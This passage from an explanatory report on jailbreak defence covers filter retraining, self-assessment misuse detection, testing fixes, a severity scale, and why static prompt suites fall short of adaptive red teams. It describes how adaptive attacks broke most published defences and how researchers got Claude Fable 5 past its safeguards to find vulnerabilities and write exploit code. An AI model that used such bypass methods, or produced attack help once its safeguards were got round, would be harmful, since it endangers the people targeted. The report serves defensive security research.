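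All five defences in the study made the system refuse more harmless messages. The increase was smallest for the retrained filter, partly because Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep refusals at their original level. The harmless messages for training and testing came from the same public collection, so the filter may do worse on other users' messages.

These results are good evidence that a filter can generalise from very few examples. They don't show how quickly a developer could respond, because the study counted examples and didn't measure time. It also didn't test attackers who study the new filter and change tactics. The method assumes that the developer finds a jailbreak after the harmful answer has reached the user, so Peng and colleagues warn against relying on it where a single answer could cause serious harm.

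Later work has tested other parts of the process, such as the weekly retraining in Piet and colleagues' study. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic now finds some of the examples that updates need. After each answer, Claude follows a short instruction to assess the conversation and report whether it seems harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it.

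On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures exclude harm that both systems miss. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped improve the company's other classifiers.

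### How to test a fix

A fix can block the reported exploit perfectly and still leave the weakness behind it. Testers therefore start by replaying the exact exploit, then try reworded and translated versions, then related techniques. They also send harmless requests to see how many the fixed system wrongly refuses. These are invented results for one fix:

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
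|---|---|---|
| Exact exploit: successes | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Reworded versions: successes | 80 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Translated versions: successes | 70 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Related techniques: successes | 40 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Harmless requests: wrongful refusals | 20 of 2,000 | 70 of 2,000 |

The exact replay fails all 50 times after the fix, which is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The exposure window stays open because reworded and translated versions work. Suppose the testers ran 20 rewordings five times each, and all 12 successes came from three of them. An attacker who tried the 20 in random order would reach one of those three after about five tries on average, so the fix would delay that attacker by only a few minutes.

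The fix has had no clear effect on related techniques, since a difference of four successes could easily be chance. It has raised wrongful refusals from 1% to 3.5%, which would mean 25,000 more refusals a day on a service that handles a million harmless requests daily.

Several choices can make a fix look better than it is. If the testers' variants come from the set that trained the filter, the results will overstate how well it handles new ones. The harmless requests in the test should resemble the blocked ones, because a filter for cyberattacks is much more likely to refuse a programmer than someone asking for a recipe. A developer can also lower every success rate in the table by making the filter stricter about everything. Comparing the old and new filters at the same rate of wrongful refusals shows whether the new one is better at recognising attacks.

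### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a disputed jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The main dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the times on 12 June come from Willison (2026), a software developer's blog.

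| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives a US government order barring foreign nationals from both models |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Willison's access to Fable 5 ends |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
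| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

Limiting access took 4 hours and 38 minutes from the order, as timed by a script that Willison ran against Anthropic's service. The vulnerable version was publicly accessible for less than four days. The time to containment is unknown because neither Anthropic's account nor *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the date Anthropic learned of the bypass. CNAS says the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

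Anthropic's 12 June statement, quoted by Willison, described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which the government had supplied only verbal evidence. The company later reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. It concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

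Government officials, by contrast, described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. CNAS called the jailbreak's severity contested and said the researchers had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* notes that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block this type of use.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, rejected the label "jailbreak". Anthropic had shown her the government's report, and she said Anthropic wasn't paying her. In her account, quoted by Willison, the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the fixes. Moussouris argued that defenders need this help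 and that removing it would make the model worse at repairing software.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. A safeguard can fail to do its job even if the information it lets through is available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported output gave attackers little they couldn't already get. They are weaker evidence of the technique's full potential, because strong and weak models can perform equally well on easy vulnerabilities. A better test would apply the same technique to tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete, but Anthropic's account reports no results from such a test.

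Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the rare answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It gave no separate rates for reworded, translated or related attacks. At a block rate of 99.5%, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. This makes sense if the aim is to protect only Fable 5's unusual abilities, but a blocked request may still be answered.

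Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement is useful outside support, but it isn't a published replication of the 99% figure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI failed to break Fable 5 in July, but that result is evidence about the model's general robustness, not about the fix.

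### The draft severity scale

The dispute persuaded Anthropic that the industry needed a common way to rate jailbreaks, and in early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

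| Axis | What testers can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond existing tools | Whether other models and tools can do the same tasks | How much it would help an expert, and how severe the consequences could be |
| Breadth: how many offensive tasks it works on | The share of different tasks on which it succeeds | Which tasks count as different |
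| Ease of weaponization: how little effort turns the technique into an attack | Attempts, reproduction rate and expert hours | How skilled the likely attackers are |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Whether it is already public, and what an independent search costs | Whether the people who know it will keep it secret |

Breadth and ease of weaponization depend mostly on measured transfer and effort. Discoverability depends partly on these measurements, but a search that finds no jailbreak gives only a lower bound on the effort needed to find one. Capability gain depends most on judgement, and a score of zero on it ends the process and makes the jailbreak CJS-0, regardless of the other axes.

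*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples at opposite ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from ordinary tutorials.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. The rule prevents a developer from lowering a high score afterwards, but the developer can still score the axes too low in the first place.

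A later assessment can still give a jailbreak a lower level if the outside world has changed. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell at that time, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have provided a large capability gain. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak with the same output today would provide no gain and be rated CJS-0.

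This moving baseline is reasonable for estimating how much danger a jailbreak adds. But it includes other companies' models, so weak safeguards at one developer can lower the severity assigned to a jailbreak at another. It also favours Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute. If Anthropic's tests captured everything the Amazon technique could do, the technique's capability gain would be at or near zero, however easily it got past the safeguards.

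Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately after it confirms the severity. This commitment doesn't cover the time spent confirming and rating the report. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels 24 hours a day, which should shorten the wait before confirmation and rating begin.

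### Criticism and later proposals

The scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes of CVSS. Many organisations used CVSS scores alone to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. A US federal directive has since replaced CVSS-based rules for fixing flaws with ones that include such factors.

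The same jailbreak technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic's draft rates the technique, so each customer would still have to work out the danger in its own product, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

The article also objects to developers maintaining the scale that rates their own models. It prefers an independent standards body and suggests building on the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a nonprofit security organisation. The article's author is a founding member of that project, but developers do have a conflict of interest. Capability gain can cancel the other axes, and it is also the axis on which developers have the most room for judgement.

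CNAS had proposed different axes a few days before Anthropic's draft appeared: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion roughly match capability gain and discoverability. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long agent task, which the draft doesn't score separately. Under the CNAS proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported attack and its variants and test them on other companies' models. Someone other than the developer would then make the measurements, although the government would still have to judge how dangerous the output was.

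In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. A scale shared by several companies would make their reports easier to compare, but the objection to self-rating would remain unless someone outside those companies also checked the scores.

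## Static prompt suites: what they test and why they are not red teams

After a developer has contained an exploit, the prompt behind it can still serve as a test. Developers and researchers collect such prompts into static prompt suites, fixed sets of attacks that they run unchanged against each new system. A suite is cheap and easy to repeat. At $0.05 per query, running 200 prompts costs $10. But readers may mistake a low success rate on old attacks for evidence of resistance to new ones.

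### The life of a prompt

Someone finds a jailbreak prompt by trying many wordings on a particular model and keeping one that works. If they publish it, researchers add it to their test sets, and developers add it to their training data or use it to train a filter. Later models refuse it, but it often stays in the test sets. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers now commonly test new defences on fixed sets of prompts that worked on earlier models.

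A prompt can also fail on a model that nobody has patched against it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes trying to reuse archived jailbreaks as safety-training data, with one prompt for each of 200 HarmBench requests. Some of the prompts didn't work even on models without the defence, so the researchers generated new ones until they had working attacks for more than 90% of the training requests. A suite full of such ineffective prompts would give almost any model a good score. Testers can identify these prompts by first running the suite on an unguarded model.

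The meaning of a score therefore depends on the history of the prompts. If a developer collects every exploit that has worked on its system and fixes each one, the success rate on that collection should be close to zero, even if an attacker could easily find another. This effect is much weaker when the developer has never seen the suite, because nobody has adjusted the system to pass it.

### What 200 failed prompts can establish

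Suppose a tester draws 200 prompts at random from a large archive and runs each once, and none works. By the rule of thumb behind FAR.AI's bound, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200) of the prompts in the archive work on this system.

The bound is weaker if the prompts resemble each other. The 200 prompts might be ten templates, each applied to 20 requests. If the template alone determines whether an attack works, the tester has only ten independent results, and the bound on the share of working templates rises to 26%. If the developer trained on these 200 prompts but not on the rest of the archive, the result doesn't bound the success rate of those other prompts.

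The 200 failures don't limit how often new attempts might succeed. The archived prompts could all fail whether the success rate of new attempts is one in 20 or one in 20 million. The tester can estimate that rate only by making new attempts.

### Old prompts compared with new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten safety filters on public prompts and on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy differed by only 6.5 percentage points between the two sets.

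Young suspects contamination, meaning that the public prompts were in the filters' training data. That could explain the gap, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. The new prompts mostly present harmful requests as business or research tasks, which may be harder to recognise even for a filter trained on neither set. The public prompts also include many harmless requests, which a filter gets right by letting them through, while 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. A cleaner test would use new prompts written in the same styles as the public ones, with the same share of harmless requests.

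Google DeepMind found a similar gap in a monitor that hadn't trained on either kind of prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes, which read a model's internal activity, on requests for help with cyberattacks. They disguised the requests with published jailbreaks or had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a new story around each one. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that three monitors missed:

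| Monitor | Published jailbreaks | Newly written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The probe chosen for further tests | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify prompts | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| A simple linear probe | 70.5% | 47.6% |

A developer who tested only published jailbreaks would prefer the chosen probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the probe missed twice as many of the new prompts as Gemini did. Contamination of the probe can't explain this reversal, though Gemini may have seen the published jailbreaks in training. Kramár and colleagues tuned the instructions for writing the new prompts to get more of them past a monitor, which may have widened the gap. The simple linear probe did worse on the published jailbreaks than on the new prompts, so new attacks aren't always harder to detect.

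A system can also learn what a typical jailbreak looks like. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, applied known jailbreak techniques to 264 harmful requests and tested them on eight open models (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Unsafe responses rose from 11.1% for the plain requests to 18.7% for the jailbreaks, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

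Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including real robustness, misunderstood prompts and judge errors. The models may also have refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asked for. An attacker could then do better by sending the request without the jailbreak template. A tester can check for this by putting harmless requests into the same templates and seeing whether the model refuses them too.

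MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private because developers could train against public ones and improve their scores without making their systems more robust. The prompts still use techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so the benchmark measures resistance to known techniques, even if no developer has seen the exact wording.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

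In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the most direct comparison of static and adaptive tests. They took 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections and attacked each with methods chosen to suit it. Most of the defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

They used four kinds of attacker. All four propose an attack, score the result, keep what looks promising and use it to make the next proposal:

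- A gradient-based attacker calculates which changes to the text should bring the model closer to the wanted answer.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that learns from a score for each attack.
- A search attacker uses a language model to rewrite the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

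The automated attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time:

| How the defence works | Success rate of automated attacks |
|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting 99%, RPO 98%, Prompt Sandwiching 95% |
| Trains the model on earlier attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Adds a separate filter | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
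| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

The rates for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. MELON's rate was 76% before Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker details of how it works. They warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because they used each defence's original test procedure where they could, and those procedures differ.

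The contrast is clearest for MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injections. Its developers had reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that use tools, succeeded 2% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time in the same kind of setting.

A static attack can also fail to distinguish between systems. One fixed AgentDojo attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of seven added defences, so all eight configurations would have received the same perfect score on that attack. The adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of the scenarios, depending on the defence.

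Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with the human participants on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. The search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The human result pools many people's attempts, whereas the search ran once per scenario, so it doesn't show that a typical person beat the search. Of the only three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a failed automated search is weak evidence of safety, since people broke all of the roughly nine scenarios that it couldn't.

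The study covers models and defences from 2025 or earlier, so its success rates are a poor guide to today's strongest systems. Its objection to static tests still applies, because a newer system can also resist old attacks while its resistance to new ones remains unknown.

### Whether a defence can fail and what that costs

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence isn't truly secure if a day's work on a GPU cluster can break it, and say they weren't trying to study how hard each defence is to break. Their standard is sensible for judging a claim of robustness, but a developer may also want to know how much a defence slows an attacker down.

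Their results for MetaSecAlign and the model it was built from give a hint of the difference:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of one fixed attack | 35% | 5% |
| Success rate of the adaptive search | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to a first success | 14 | 37 |

The extra training hardly reduced the share of scenarios that the search could break, but the search needed about 2.6 times as many queries to break them. The medians are only a rough measure of the attacker's effort because they leave out the failed scenarios and the work of the attacking model. The results show that MetaSecAlign can't protect an agent from a determined attacker. Deciding whether it is worth adding alongside account limits and monitoring would require a proper measurement of the effort it demands from attackers.

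### Whether the attacker needs feedback

Unlike a static suite, an adaptive search uses new prompts and learns from the target's answers. The tests on Gemini's monitoring suggest that this learning sometimes adds nothing.

Kramár and colleagues gave an attacking model up to ten steps to get each of 100 requests past the monitor and obtain a harmful answer. After each step, they told the attacker whether it had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. They ran this 20 times per request. To estimate how well the attacker would have done by starting afresh every time, they put each request's first-step success rate into the formula for independent attempts.

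On average across the requests, two or more fresh attempts did better than the same number of adaptive steps. Better instructions for the attacker raised its first-step success rate from 20% to 26% but didn't change this result. When the attacker also saw examples of successes and failures from other runs, adaptive steps did better, but only negligibly. With only 20 runs per request, the formula tends to underestimate the success of fresh attempts, so their advantage probably isn't an artefact of the method.

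The result supports using fresh attempts as a baseline for adaptive attacks. Because each fresh attempt produced a new prompt, the result doesn't justify replacing the red team with a static suite, whose prompts are fixed.

Feedback may also matter more against other defences. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, the first simple attempts all failed. Midway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a precise attack. Repeating the first attempts would probably have achieved little.

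### What static suites do well

A static suite can separate strong systems from weak ones with little effort. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran several suites on ten models and counted the pairs of models whose 95% intervals for the attack success rate didn't overlap. HarmBench's requests worked only 18.4% of the time on average, but they separated 34 of the 45 pairs.

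More effective attacks didn't necessarily separate the models better. A suite of jailbreaks chosen to work on as many models as possible had an average success rate of 81.8% but separated only 32 pairs of models. When nearly every prompt works on every model, the scores can't differ much. The same happens when nearly every prompt fails, which is why FAR.AI's fixed combinations couldn't rank Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

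Giving every system the same prompts also removes one source of unfairness, since an adaptive attacker may get lucky against one model or have a larger budget against another. The prompts may still suit some models better than others.

### Turning discoveries into regression tests

Software developers use regression tests to check that an update hasn't brought back an old fault. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a two-stage version for products built on language models. In the exploration stage, people or automated attackers search for ways to make the product break its rules. In the consolidation stage, developers turn some of the successful attacks into repeatable tests.

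Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed regression suite whenever the model version, prompt templates, retrieval system or document collection changes substantially. Any of these changes can make a product less safe, even if nobody has edited its own code. The tests check for broken rules, such as a weaker refusal or a leaked identifier. They don't require identical wording, because a model can refuse safely in many ways.

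An exploit that works only some of the time needs several runs, because a single run can pass even if the fix has done nothing. The formula for the number of attempts to a first success also gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of exposing a useless fix:

| Reproduction rate before the fix | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |

More runs also mean more false alarms. A suite of 200 exploits with nine runs each produces 1,800 responses. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, it will raise about 18 false alarms on a perfectly safe system. A person should therefore read the flagged responses before the developer blocks an update.

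The suite can contain only what exploration has found. A company that stops exploring and only reruns the suite will learn whether old faults have returned but nothing about new ones. Zhou recommends periodically adding newly discovered prompts because fixed sets become outdated as models and their uses change.

### Suites that renew themselves

Several projects try to keep the convenience of a fixed suite while replacing its prompts. *Jailbreak Distillation* describes a pipeline that runs existing attack methods on four small open models, pools the resulting prompts and selects those that work on several of the four. Testers then run these on other models. The compute-intensive attack searches run only once per suite, and rerunning the pipeline with new attacks or models produces a new suite. The method depends on attacks transferring from the small models, so it will miss weaknesses that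 only the model being tested has.

*MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 520 tasks for AI agents that operate a simulated phone, and it adapts to its targets. When an attack fails, the system checks whether the agent refused or couldn't complete the task, and uses the answer to choose its next approach. Across ten models, this raised the average success rate from 69.6% to 85.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting, because the baseline allowed only two runs per task and the adaptive search used more.

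The search also changed how the models ranked. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest attack success rate in the baseline, at 50.7%, but its rate rose to 83.6% under the search, higher than those of Kimi K3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. It had refused in 5.7% of the baseline runs and completed 49% of harmless tasks in another test, so much of its apparent safety probably came from difficulty operating the phone.

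Wang and colleagues then used observed failures to generate 50 new tasks. These worked on the first run 96% of the time on Qwen3.5-122B, and 36% to 82% of the time on the nine other models. The system checks that new tasks are feasible and differ from existing ones, then freezes the collection as a new release, so every model tested on that release gets the same tasks. The researchers did all of this in a simulator, which lacks some of a real phone's protections and live services.

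In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) discuss a related contamination problem in tests of AI agents' hacking skills. Contamination makes an agent look more capable in those tests, whereas it makes a system look safer in a jailbreak suite. As a warning, they cite intrusion detection, where researchers used some datasets for more than a decade even though the data had become obsolete within two years.

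Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, which changes its basket of goods as people's purchases change. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a live set based on recent vulnerabilities. Testing on real systems could cause harm and would be hard to repeat. Having AI agents write the tasks would save human effort, but those agents may share the blind spots of the agent under test. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend using varied models and training data to reduce this risk, though they don't expect to eliminate it.

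Updating a suite also makes scores from different years hard to compare. If attacks succeed 10% of the time on a system with last year's suite and 25% of the time on its successor with this year's, the successor may be weaker or the new suite may be harder. Running both suites on both systems would help tell which. Developers can also train on the new suite once it is public, so it too gradually becomes less useful.

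### Which decisions each test can support

| Test | Decision it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static suite that the developer hasn't trained on | Rejecting a system that falls to well-known attacks, or choosing between systems with very different scores | How to rank systems on which almost nothing works |
| Regression suite of fixed exploits | Holding back an update that has reopened an old weakness | Whether the update has created a new weakness |
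| Renewed suite, frozen for each release | Comparing systems on recent attacks | Whether an attack designed for one of them would work |
| New adaptive search | Rejecting a claim of robustness when the search succeeds | What a different attacker or a larger budget would achieve, when it fails |
| Cost measurement | Deciding whether a defence raises the cost enough to deter a particular attacker | Whether a cheaper method exists that nobody has tried |

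A developer can run the regression suite on every update and block the release if the update fails. A pass justifies further testing, but not approval of a system that could cause serious harm. Approving such a system also requires new searches by people and automated attackers who know about the defences, can change their methods, and have at least as large a budget as the attackers the developer wants to stop. For a low-risk product, a static suite and a short new search may be enough, because a missed exploit would do little harm and the developer could fix it later.
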